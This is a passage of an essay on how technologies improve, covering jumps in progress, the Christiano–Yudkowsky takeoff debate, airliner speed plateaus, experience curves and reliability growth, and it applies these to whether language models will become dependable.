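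The staircase does not necessarily conflict with the AI Impacts results. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years' worth of progress it represents, minus the years since the last record. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the jump is therefore zero. A light bulb that improves by 12% after 20 years, as such bulbs usually do, is exactly on trend. Progress can stop and start from one year to the next and still be slow and fairly steady over a century.

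Much of the disagreement about whether progress is gradual is therefore about which metric and time scale to use. But some jumps still appear over longer time scales. For example, nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb by extrapolating from the history of chemical explosives.

### Faster progress after a first version

A new technology can change the rate of later improvement even without a large jump. Korzekwa estimated that the highest intensity available from artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the first laser, in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years.

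AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* gives an even shorter doubling time of four months for those 15 years. This raises the total improvement over the period from about a billion times to about 35 trillion times. Korzekwa inferred many of the underlying intensities from incomplete records, and no other researcher checked those inferences. The exact speed is very uncertain, but progress became much faster on either figure.

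Yet AI Impacts did not count the first laser as a jump. The jump came in 1943, when scientists on the Manhattan Project needed very bright flashes to photograph test implosions. They surrounded high explosives with argon gas, which the shock wave heated to about 25,000 degrees. The resulting flash was an advance equal to about 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1960 the trend was already steep enough that the laser did not stand out from it.

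Other technologies changed pace as well. Telecommunications performance, measured as data multiplied by the distance it travels, doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until researchers found a new class of ceramics in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it is right, a jump often means that more fast progress will follow.

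Korzekwa's explanation is that the crude first version leaves many easy improvements undone, and that engineers find them faster once they have a working device. This should produce an early burst of progress, but Korzekwa is less sure that it could explain accelerations lasting decades.

Korzekwa pointed out that computer hardware is an obvious counterexample. Its progress stayed remarkably smooth while the underlying technology changed completely, from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips containing many transistors. One possible reason is that manufacturers can keep using the old component until the new one has caught up. The kind of transistor in nearly all modern chips was worse than its predecessor for its first few years, so its arrival caused no jump. This would explain the lack of jumps, but not why the pace stayed so similar.

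Like Rosenberg's thesis, the pattern of faster progress probably describes successful technologies better than new technologies in general. For the laser, progress sped up in intensity, which was not what most users needed. Some uses did come quickly, including eye surgery within 18 months. But fast progress on the most impressive measure doesn't mean equally fast progress on cost, safety or reliability.

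### Steady progress that looks sudden

Some jumps happen because a technology has to pass a threshold on one quality before its other qualities matter. Aeroplanes are the clearest case. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculated that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump. But no aeroplane had the range to cross non-stop until 1919, and aeroplanes got faster in the meantime. The bomber that crossed that year travelled about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts scored this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean.

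Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, when they cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to go extremely fast to get that far, so one with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace noted that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump.

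The same thing can happen with reliability. Suppose a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability $p^n$. The table shows the results for a short job and a long one.

| Success rate at each step | 10-step job succeeds | 100-step job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
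| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The same progress can look gradual or sudden depending on how many steps a job has. If the success rate on each step rises gradually from 95% to 99.9%, someone who measures single steps sees an improvement of about five percentage points. For someone who needs the 100-step job, a tool that nearly always failed now nearly always works, while someone with ten-step jobs had a moderately useful tool from the start.

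The timing can be surprising too. Suppose the failure rate at each step starts at 5% and falls steadily, halving every year. The 100-step job will succeed 0.6% of the time at first, then 8% after one year, 28% after two and 53% after three. A user who is happy with even odds waits about three years, but one who needs 99% waits about nine, and the tool will seem almost good enough for most of that time.

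Real jobs are usually more forgiving, because a person or a machine can often notice a mistake and correct it. With good checking, the long job becomes practical much earlier. But mistakes can also cluster, when one early misunderstanding spoils everything after it. The table is therefore a poor forecast for any particular tool. It does show that sudden usefulness isn't evidence of a sudden technical advance, and that a tool can improve quickly while still being useless for a job.

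### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that things people badly want should rarely improve in jumps. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the slightly worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will probably make it first. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) applies this argument to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that transforms it almost as much. A company could leap far ahead only if it and all its rivals had overlooked a long series of smaller, profitable improvements.

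Christiano proposed a test of whether AI develops gradually. If it does, the world economy should double over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long, so even "gradual" development in this sense would be a drastic change.

The AI Impacts cases show what can happen when the argument's two conditions don't hold. The first condition is that many people are trying to improve the technology. Before the 1940s hardly anyone was trying to maximise the peak intensity of light, which left room for the argon flash to be a huge advance. The physicist Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought that someone could have built a laser as early as 1930. The second condition is that a slightly worse version is nearly as valuable. An aeroplane with 95% of the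 range needed to cross the Atlantic can't make the crossing, and uranium just short of the critical mass doesn't explode. Many people are trying to improve AI, so whether the argument applies depends on whether AI also has thresholds like these.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, thinks improvement may come in jumps. His best-known example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have a fairly recent common ancestor and similar brains, but chimpanzees can't do engineering at all. Modest biological changes made an enormous difference to what humans could do. Paul Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for skill at technology. AI companies are aiming directly at useful abilities, so they should develop partial versions of those abilities first.

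Yudkowsky also doubted that smooth trends were much help in advance, because people can nearly always find a graph in hindsight on which events followed a straight line, but it's hard to know beforehand which graph to draw. He was willing to extend a trend a little way into the future, but thought it might break. He also thought weaker AI might have little effect on the economy before stronger AI arrived, for instance because regulation kept it out of the places where it would be most useful.

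Christiano replied that this view should affect predictions about ordinary events, so someone who thinks trends break often should be able to name a few and bet against them. In late 2021 the two had trouble finding something to bet on, partly because their predictions for the next few years were similar. They did disagree about whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. Christiano at first gave it less than 4%, and later about 8%.

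In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but this one result should only double a neutral observer's confidence in him relative to Christiano. The way it happened fits Christiano's view fairly well, because a slightly worse system came first. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's system had scored one point short of gold, after taking up to three days on problems that the students had to solve in hours. The gold-medal score still came much sooner than Christiano expected, so progress can be gradual in this sense and surprise someone who believes in gradual progress.

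Yudkowsky and Christiano are also closer than their argument makes them sound. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reported that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt leap to very advanced AI. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online essay, points out that an economic test may miss gradual progress altogether. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth would still be below 6% after five years but would reach about 45% after ten, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

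Both men were arguing about very powerful AI, but Christiano's reasoning also applies to the everyday mistakes of language models. Many companies want a model that people can trust without checking its work, so a nearly trustworthy one should come first. It would be nearly as valuable for some jobs but not for others. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time is already very good for a task with a few steps, but it will fail a 100-step task more often than not.

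## Technologies that stopped improving or never became good

The argument from past technologies also depends on technologies improving until they are good. But a technology can improve for decades, gradually or in jumps, and still stop before it becomes good. Many others never improved much, and most people have never heard of them.

A technology can stop improving on a performance metric because engineers reach a physical limit, because further progress would cost more than it is worth, because users don't need anything better, or because a rival technology replaces it. If it stops improving because users are satisfied, it is good enough, at least for those users. In the other cases, it can stop at any level of performance, good or bad.

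### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Airliner speeds rose for about 30 years and then leveled off. Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, presents this history as a warning to the computer industry. In the 1920s an airliner flew at about 105 miles an hour. The DC-3 flew at about 205 in the 1930s, the Boeing Stratocruiser at about 300 in the 1940s, and the Boeing 707 at nearly 620 in the late 1950s. Speed had doubled roughly every 13 years. At that rate, airliners would have flown at more than 12,000 miles an hour by 2014, but the most advanced airliner that year, the Boeing 787, was slightly slower than the 707.

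In the 1960s Boeing expected airliners to keep getting faster, so it put its best engineers on the 2707, which was meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound. Works That Work, a design magazine, reports that Boeing thought the 747 less important. Boeing saw the 747 as a stopgap that airlines would soon use only for cargo, and gave it a hump to make it easier to load with freight. Congress cancelled the 2707's funding in 1971, and airliners today still look much like the 747.

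The Anglo-French Concorde worked technically but never came close to paying for itself. It carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003 and halved the time it took to cross the Atlantic. CNN Money's *Goodbye, Concorde* (2003) put its development cost at $34 billion in 2003 dollars. According to *Concorde History*, the 16 production aircraft cost another £654 million to build, and the two governments recovered only £278 million of that by selling them. The last five went to their national airlines for a token franc or pound each.

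Concorde was also expensive to fly. Travel Radar puts its operating cost in 1972 at $3,800 an hour, compared with $1,835 for a 707. Concorde made a crossing in about half the time, so the trip cost roughly the same in either aircraft, but Concorde spread that cost over only 100 seats, while a 707 had about 150 and a 747 more than 350. The oil price rise of 1973 then hurt Concorde more because it burned far more fuel per passenger.

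Some people were happy to pay for Concorde's speed. In 1983 a return ticket from London to New York cost £2,399 on Concorde and £1,986 in first class on an ordinary jet, so a first-class passenger who switched to Concorde paid about £60 extra for each hour saved. Most passengers flew in cheaper seats, so switching would have cost them far more per hour.

Extra speed also becomes less valuable as speed rises. On a 3,500-mile flight, going from 300 to 600 miles an hour saves almost six hours. The next doubling saves about three hours, and the one after that an hour and a half. But each doubling roughly quadruples air resistance if the shape of the aircraft and the density of the air stay the same. Supersonic aircraft avoid some of this drag by flying higher, where the air is thinner, but they create shock waves, which add more.

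People on the ground hear those shock waves as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to see whether the public would tolerate them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). The test helped turn opinion against supersonic airliners, and in 1973 the FAA effectively banned civilian supersonic flight over land. The ban closed off many of the routes on which Concorde might have earned money.

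Cegłowski thought the deeper reason was that ordinary jets were already good enough, since very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. This is hard to separate from cost, because most passengers would presumably have taken the supersonic flight if the ticket had cost the same.

This kind of stop can be temporary, because costs and laws change. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit on noise, and it hopes to finish the new rules by mid-2027. The American company Boom Supersonic is developing an airliner called Overture, and in November it ran a prototype of the engine's core (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026). United Airlines has agreed to buy 15 of the aircraft if they meet its requirements, but its head said in October that Overture would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture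 Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Even if Overture succeeds, it will be slower than Concorde, flying at 1.7 times the speed of sound.

Airliners kept improving in other ways after they stopped getting faster. New ones are far safer than those of the late 1960s and burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger. One quality of a technology can therefore stall for half a century while others get much better.

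### A hot chip, a perfect recording and a better cable

Computer chips ran into a physical limit on clock speed, the number of basic cycles a chip completes each second. Intel's new personal-computer processor of 1985 ran at 16 million cycles a second. Its fastest in 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, so clock speed doubled about every two and a half years. Nearly two decades later, the fastest chips reached about 6 billion, a gain of less than 60%.

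Heat was the problem. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is the capacitance of its circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they made transistors smaller, so they could raise the clock speed without producing much more heat. By the mid-2000s they could not lower it much further, because the transistors had begun to leak current even when switched off. Intel had been working on a 7-gigahertz chip that gave off 150 watts, according to Cegłowski, but it changed course and began putting several processors on each chip instead. Computers kept improving, but an old program no longer ran much faster on each new chip. Programmers had to rewrite it to divide the work.

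Enthusiasts who cool their chips with liquid nitrogen or helium have only reached a little above 9 gigahertz. It therefore seems unlikely that Intel could have built a 20-gigahertz processor if people had wanted one, though Cegłowski thought it probably still could have.

Recorded sound stopped improving for most people because they could not hear any further improvement. A compact disc stores 44,100 samples a second, which lets it capture frequencies up to half that rate, or about 22,000 cycles a second. Human hearing reaches about 20,000 at best. Around 2000 the industry introduced two formats with much higher sampling rates, but few people bought them. Many listeners switched to MP3 files, which sounded slightly worse but were more convenient. Once a technology is good enough in one respect, users may give up some of that quality to get something else.

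Copper telephone cables were still improving when optical fibre replaced them. A transatlantic cable laid in 1976 carried about 4,000 conversations at once, roughly 30 times as many as the best cable of ten years earlier. Rosenberg gives a figure of nearly 1.5 million conversations for the fibre-optic cables of the early 1990s. Someone in 1976 could have correctly predicted that transatlantic calls would become cheap and plentiful, but wrongly expected copper to make them so. Language models could likewise be replaced by another kind of AI while they are still improving.

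### Could language models go the way of airliners?

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, wondered in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026) whether language models might follow the course Cegłowski described. He accepted that recent progress makes superhuman models possible. But the cost of training the most advanced models has been rising about fivefold a year, and at some point further improvement may not be worth the money or the energy.

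Raffel also thought current models are already good enough for many tasks. For example, the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, an advanced model from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a simple display bug. It built an elaborate system for running the program and taking screenshots, then fixed the bug by changing two lines. Raffel suspected that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. According to many reports, small models that run on a home computer are already useful for programming and approaching the best models of late 2025. Raffel therefore suggested that developers might do better to shrink good-enough models than to keep building larger ones.

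The comparison with aeroplanes fits everyday tasks best, since few people who ask for a taco recipe would notice if the model could also solve open problems in mathematics. It fits difficult work less well, because a faster aeroplane can save at most the duration of the flight, while the value of solving harder problems has no obvious limit.

Language models also differ from Concorde in their costs. Concorde burned extra fuel on every flight, but a company trains a model once and can spread that cost over all its users, although larger models usually cost more to run as well. Raffel also cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth in two years. Supersonic flight never became cheap in this way, which may be why airliners are still subsonic.

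A technology that is good enough for its current uses can also stop being good enough when a new use appears. In 2014 Cegłowski said that the chip industry was turning away from very high performance because most people did not need it. That was reasonable for web browsing and phone calls, but a few years later AI companies were buying as many powerful chips as they could get, in large part to train language models.

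Even if Raffel is right, language models could still lose their present faults. Raffel is mostly asking about capability, and the airliner's history suggests that a technology can become much more dependable after its most impressive measure stops rising. A long plateau might even help, since engineers would have more time to find the faults in each design. But users who can't easily check a model's answers still need more dependable models, and progress could stop before they get them if the cost of making models trustworthy outgrew the benefit.

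### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests a forecasting method on 53 technologies and compares the cost records of three ways of producing energy, which show how widely results can differ. All figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Technology | What the record measures | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Fuel needed to produce a unit of electricity | No long-run trend in about 150 years |
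| Nuclear power | Electricity from new US plants | Up two to three times since the 1950s |
| Solar modules | Capacity to produce one watt in full sunlight | Down about 2,330 times from 1956 to 2013 |

The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, but coal cost about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 a watt to $0.82, an average drop of almost 13% a year.

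These records measure different things, and Farmer and Lafond warn against reading them as a comparison of total costs. The coal figures exclude the power station, which became considerably cheaper to build during the 20th century. The solar figures cover only the modules, and the cost of the rest of a solar installation has fallen more slowly in recent years. Still, these differences are much too small to explain why one cost fell more than two-thousandfold while another doubled or tripled.

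Nuclear and solar power are the most useful pair to compare, because they became practical at almost the same time. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use in 1958, on a satellite. At the time, nuclear power would have seemed much closer to being a cheap source of electricity. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

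The difference has several plausible explanations. Better coal-mining machinery has to make up for the loss of the seams that were easiest to mine. A nuclear power station is a huge project built largely on site, and a change to one part often forces changes to others. US regulators also added safety requirements over the years, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Solar modules are small, nearly identical and made by the million, so manufacturers can try a change cheaply and soon see whether it works. They could also borrow materials and methods from computer chip makers.

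South Korea built a series of reactors to similar designs, and its reported construction costs fell. So the rising cost of nuclear power elsewhere may not have been inevitable, and how people build a technology may matter as much as the technology itself.

### The failures that nobody remembers

Coal and nuclear power are well known, but most disappointing technologies are not. This leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose 100 technologies start out poor and 20 of them become good. If people remember only those 20, the success rate on a list of famous technologies will be 100% instead of the true 20%. It would be 100% regardless of how many other technologies had failed.

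Adding a few famous failures such as Concorde to a list of successful technologies does not remove the bias toward successes. If 20 of 100 technologies succeed, and people remember every success but only one failure in ten, the list will contain 20 successes and eight failures. The success rate will then seem to be 71% instead of 20%.

Rosenberg's remark that most attempts at innovation fail suggests that lists of famous successes leave out many failures. But a technology such as the aeroplane can succeed even when hundreds of companies fail to make a good one. Language models have also passed the stages at which most attempts fail, since they work and many people pay for them. Their prospects are therefore better than the failure rate of all attempts suggests, though worse than a list of famous successes suggests.

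It would be better to start with a complete list of technologies and see how each one turned out. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) came closest to this in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They grouped about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into candidate technologies, each made up of patents that shared both a US class and an international class. After removing overlaps and groups with fewer than 100 patents, they had 1,757 technologies, which covered 97% of the patents.

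Singh and colleagues had no direct performance records for most of these, so they estimated how fast each one was improving from its patents. They measured how central each patent was in the network of citations, meaning how often it lay on a chain of citations between other patents. Earlier work on 30 technologies with good performance records had found that those with more central patents tended to improve faster. Leaving out a small statistical correction, the estimated rate of improvement is

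$$K = e^{6.22X - 4.97}$$

where $X$ is the average centrality of a technology's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates vary enormously.

| Estimated improvement per year | Time to become twice as good | Share of technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Over 13 years | 8% |
| Under 12.5% | Over 5.5 years | More than 60% |
| Under 25% | Over 2.7 years | 83% |
| Over 36.5% (the estimate for computer chips) | Under 1.9 years | 11% |

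Technologies improved by an average of 19% a year, but a few very fast ones pull that average up. Drugs improved by 7% a year, batteries and fuel cells by 13%, and semiconductor devices by 43%. The slowest, mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles, improved by 1.9% a year, and the fastest, software for managing computer networks, by 229%. In the published version, the range was 2% to 216%, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, and more than 80% of technologies still improved by less than 25% a year.

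Rates like these matter a great deal for a technology that still needs to improve a lot. If a tool fails in 1% of cases and its users can accept only one failure in 10,000, its failure rate has to fall 100-fold. That would take about 37 years if the rate fell by 12.5% a year on the same compounding scale, and about 13 years at the rate for computer chips.

Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies that improve quickly have parts engineers can change separately, as in well-designed software, and benefit from advances in other fields. The number of patents in a technology, a rough measure of the effort people put into it, explained only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates.

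A technology can improve slowly and still be good. Candles and clothes hangers were among the slowest to improve, and they were good enough long ago. The study measures how fast technologies improve, and it would need a usability threshold for each one to show how many became good.

The method also can't detect failure, because its formula always gives a positive improvement rate. Even a technology whose patents had the lowest possible centrality would get a rate of about 0.7% a year. A technology that was getting more expensive, as nuclear power did, would still appear to be improving. Survivorship bias probably affects the estimates too. The formula is based on 30 technologies with long performance records, and people rarely keep such records for something that soon disappears. The study also left out groups with fewer than 100 patents, which may include both young and abandoned technologies.

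The estimates for software are especially uncertain because, as Singh and colleagues note, researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods. The 20 fastest-improving technologies all depend on software, so the highest estimated rates are also the hardest to check. This makes them less encouraging for language models than they might seem.

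## Why technologies improve, and why reliability comes slowly

Solar modules became thousands of times cheaper, while the price of coal for power plants stayed about the same. Much of the research on these differences starts from the observation that products get cheaper as people make more of them. Reliability follows a similar pattern as engineers find and fix faults, but it often has to improve much more before a product is good enough.

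### The experience curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described how the cost of an aeroplane fell as a factory made more of the same model. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, relates the cost of one unit, $c$, to cumulative production, $y$, which is the total number of units made so far:

$$c(y) \propto y^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling cumulative production multiplies the cost by $2^{-\alpha}$. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical value for this factor, so the cost falls by 20% per doubling and $\alpha$ is about 0.32. At that rate, if the 100th aeroplane costs $100,000, the 200th will cost $80,000 and the 400th $64,000.

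If yearly production stays constant, each doubling of the total takes longer than the last. A factory that makes 100 aeroplanes a year doubles its total in the second year, but the next doubling takes two more years and the one after that takes four. To cut the cost to a tenth, the factory's total has to reach about 1,300 times its starting level. If cumulative production instead grows by 40% a year, the cost falls by about 10% every year.

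This makes it hard to tell whether experience lowers the cost. Production of many goods grows at a fairly steady rate, so experience and time increase together. If costs were falling for some outside reason, such as better materials from another industry, the data would look much the same. Falling costs can also increase production, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses the Second World War to separate these explanations. The US military ordered what it needed, largely regardless of price, and its orders rose and then fell. Ford, for example, began making an armoured car in May 1943, was making 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling anyway, which Wright's law would predict because cumulative production was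 still growing.

Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity and cost figures for more than 500 military products. They found that experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the average fall in cost. Results varied widely between products, and some hardly responded to experience. "Experience" here also includes anything that grew with production, such as spending on research, so the study doesn't show that workers got better through practice.

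A more basic objection is that some technologies improve before anyone produces them commercially. Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 that became much cheaper or better this way in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*. Wright's law can't explain these improvements because there was no production experience. They came from deliberate research, which produced new materials, better manufacturing processes and smaller features. In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Funk wrote that new materials were behind most of the rapid gains.

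The objection shows that a technology can improve a great deal without customers. But laboratory researchers still learn by trying things, sometimes hundreds of materials. Cumulative production may therefore be a rough stand-in for the number of attempts at improvement, and probably a better one for a single product than for a whole technology. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) concluded that a steady percentage improvement per year describes long-term progress across many designs better than experience curves do, while experience curves may suit one design made in one factory, the case Wright described.

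### A model of trial and error

McNerney and colleagues built a model in which costs depend on the number of attempts. In the model, a product consists of components that each have a cost, and changing one component can change the cost of others. A more powerful car engine, for example, may need a stronger gearbox. Improvement happens in four steps:

1. An engineer picks a component at random.
2. The engineer identifies every component whose cost depends on it, including the component itself.
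3. All of these components get new costs, drawn at random.
4. The engineer keeps the new versions if their total cost is lower, and otherwise goes back to the old ones.

In the simplest case, a component affects only itself, and each attempt to improve it produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, one attempt in ten will beat a current cost of 0.1, but only one in a hundred will beat 0.01. Each success halves the cost on average, but the next success takes about twice as many attempts. In the long run, the cost is proportional to one divided by the number of attempts.

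Links between components make success much rarer, because a redesign that improves one component will usually make another worse. Suppose the current costs again average 0.1. If two components change together, their new costs must total less than 0.2, which happens in 2% of attempts. If four change together, only about 0.1% of attempts succeed.

McNerney and colleagues showed that costs in the model eventually follow a curve like Wright's, with attempts in place of cumulative production and the exponent

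$$\alpha = \frac{1}{d^{*}\gamma}$$

The symbol $\gamma$ (gamma) stands for how hard it is to improve a single component. The chance of finding a version that costs less than some small amount $c$ is proportional to $c^{\gamma}$. Halving the target cost halves the chance of reaching it if $\gamma$ is 1 and cuts the chance to a quarter if $\gamma$ is 2.

The symbol $d^{*}$ stands for the complexity of the design. If every component affects the same number of components, counting itself, $d^{*}$ is that number. The table shows how much the product of the two matters.

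| $d^{*} \times \gamma$ | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to cut cost to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times as many |
| 6 | 11% | 1,000,000 times as many |

A product of 3 gives a fall of about 21% per doubling, since $2^{-1/3} \approx 0.79$. This is close to the typical experience curve.

In real designs, some components affect many more parts than others do. An engineer can lower a component's cost by redesigning it or another component that affects it, and the easiest redesign is the one that changes the fewest components at once. For each component, McNerney and colleagues counted how many components change in this easiest redesign. The largest of these counts, $d^{*}$, limits how fast the whole product improves, because the component that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the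 cost.

These bottlenecks also affect how smooth progress is. If many components are equally hard to improve, their improvements average out and the total cost falls steadily. If one component is the only bottleneck, the cost barely changes for long periods, then drops sharply when an engineer improves that component. This would produce the flat stretches that Sood and colleagues found in products such as light bulbs.

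The number of components has no effect on the long-run rate of improvement. A machine with thousands of parts can improve as quickly as one with ten if its parts are equally independent, though it takes longer to reach that rate. This fits the fact that solar modules have improved faster than nuclear power stations, whose parts depend on one another much more.

Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee later tested the idea on 27 technologies by counting how often their patents used words that suggest interactions between parts. Technologies whose patents used fewer such words tended to improve faster, but the correlation was 0.56, so this measure explained only about 30% of the variation in improvement rates.

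The model leaves out how engineers use science and past experience to choose what to try, and how they sometimes rearrange a design so that fewer parts depend on one another. Nobody has a good way to measure $\gamma$ or count the attempts made on a real technology. Costs in the model can also keep falling towards zero, so it can't explain why the cost of coal power stopped falling.

### How failures become rarer

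Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find failures and remove their causes. In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane found that, in tests of complex aircraft equipment, the average operating time per failure since testing began rose along a straight line when plotted against total operating time on logarithmic scales. Many other engineers have since seen the same pattern in other products.

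Written as a formula, the expected number of failures after $t$ hours of operation is

$$M(t) = a\,t^{b}$$

where $a$ sets the scale and $b$ is less than 1 if the system is improving. The failure rate at any moment is $ab\,t^{b-1}$, so the time between failures grows in proportion to $t^{1-b}$. Engineers call $1-b$ the growth slope. According to NIST's *Duane plots*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, nearly all test programmes have slopes between 0.3 and 0.6. A slope of 0.3 suggests an inexperienced team or poorly understood failures, while 0.6 is close to the best that engineers achieve.

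In one of the handbook's examples, a system failed eight times in a 1,500-hour test. The first three failures came within 145 hours, but the last three were spread over nearly 700. The growth slope was about 0.44, and by the end the system was running an estimated 333 hours between failures. Such estimates are rough because a reliable system fails too few times to provide much data. In another 1,500-hour example, from NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, ten failures gave an estimate of 310 hours, with an 80% confidence interval of 158 to 549.

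The slope strongly affects how long it takes to make a system reliable. To multiply the time between failures by ten, engineers must multiply the total operating time by $10^{1/(1-b)}$, where $1-b$ is the slope. This factor is about 2,150 at a slope of 0.3 and about 46 at a slope of 0.6.

| Increase in time between failures | Total operating time needed at slope 0.3 | Total operating time needed at slope 0.6 |
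|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| 10 times | 2,150 times as much | 46 times as much |
| 100 times | 4.6 million times as much | 2,150 times as much |

Suppose a machine has run for 1,000 hours and engineers want it to fail a tenth as often. At a slope of 0.3 they need about 2.15 million hours of operation. That would take a single machine nearly 250 years, but 1,000 copies could do it in three months, if the engineers could keep up with the repairs. So a product that many people use can become reliable much sooner than one that exists only as a few prototypes.

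Reliability grows slowly because the most common faults show up first. A fault that causes a failure every ten hours will probably appear on the first day of testing. One that causes a failure every 10,000 hours will take, on average, more than a year of continuous running to appear, and fixing it will hardly change the overall failure rate. Thousands of these rare faults together can still make a system too unreliable.

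Each doubling of experience, however, can reduce failures about as much as it reduces cost. At a slope of 0.3, the failure rate falls by 19% each time operating time doubles, which is nearly the same as the 20% fall in cost on a typical experience curve. But people often need a much larger improvement in reliability than in cost. A product that becomes 20% cheaper may attract many new buyers, but an airliner that crashes 20% less often than a very dangerous one is still very dangerous. The fatal accident rate of US jet airliners fell about 400-fold between 1959 and the 2010s. Even at a slope of 0.6, a fall that large takes about 22,000 times as much operating time.

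### When reliability stops growing

Duane's formula has no limit built into it, so a system that followed it forever would eventually almost never fail. Jones (2022), in *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, argued that growth usually stops. Jones, who works at NASA, pointed out that once the failure rate is low enough, the failures that remain are often too rare to find or impossible to correct. They continue at a constant rate, which Jones represented by adding a constant to Duane's formula:

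$$\frac{n(t)}{t} = a\,t^{-b} + c$$

Here $n(t)$ is the number of failures so far, $c$ is the rate of uncorrected failures, and $b$ now stands for the growth slope itself. If uncorrected faults cause one failure every 1,000 hours, the system will never average more than 1,000 hours between failures, no matter how long engineers test it.

The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of military equipment, describes similar limits. Engineers leave some faults alone because fixing them is too expensive or not feasible. In some programmes, reliability levelled off far below the target while new types of failure kept appearing. A team in this position may have to redesign the system and start the process again.

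Reliability growth also applies only to the conditions in which engineers tested the system. If they fix the faults that appear in cold weather and then test the system in hot weather, it may fail more often than before, even though it has fewer faults in total. Adding new functions can have the same effect. The National Research Council's panel therefore doubted that growth formulas could predict reliability beyond the very near future. The figure of 2,150 is best read as an illustration of how much the slope matters, not as a forecast for any particular machine.

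### What it takes to learn from failures

The Department of Defense calls its method for improving reliability "test, analyze, and fix". Engineers run the system until it fails, find the cause, change the design and test it again to make sure that the change worked and did not cause new failures. This only works if four conditions hold:

- people notice the failures;
- the failures are survivable, so that testing or use can continue;
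- engineers can trace each failure to a cause;
- they can fix the cause without creating new failures.

ENIAC met all four well. A dead vacuum tube stopped the machine or spoiled its results, but it did no lasting damage and the staff could soon replace it. The Atlantic cable of 1858 did much worse because its faults were under the sea and, once it failed, the company had no working cable to learn from.

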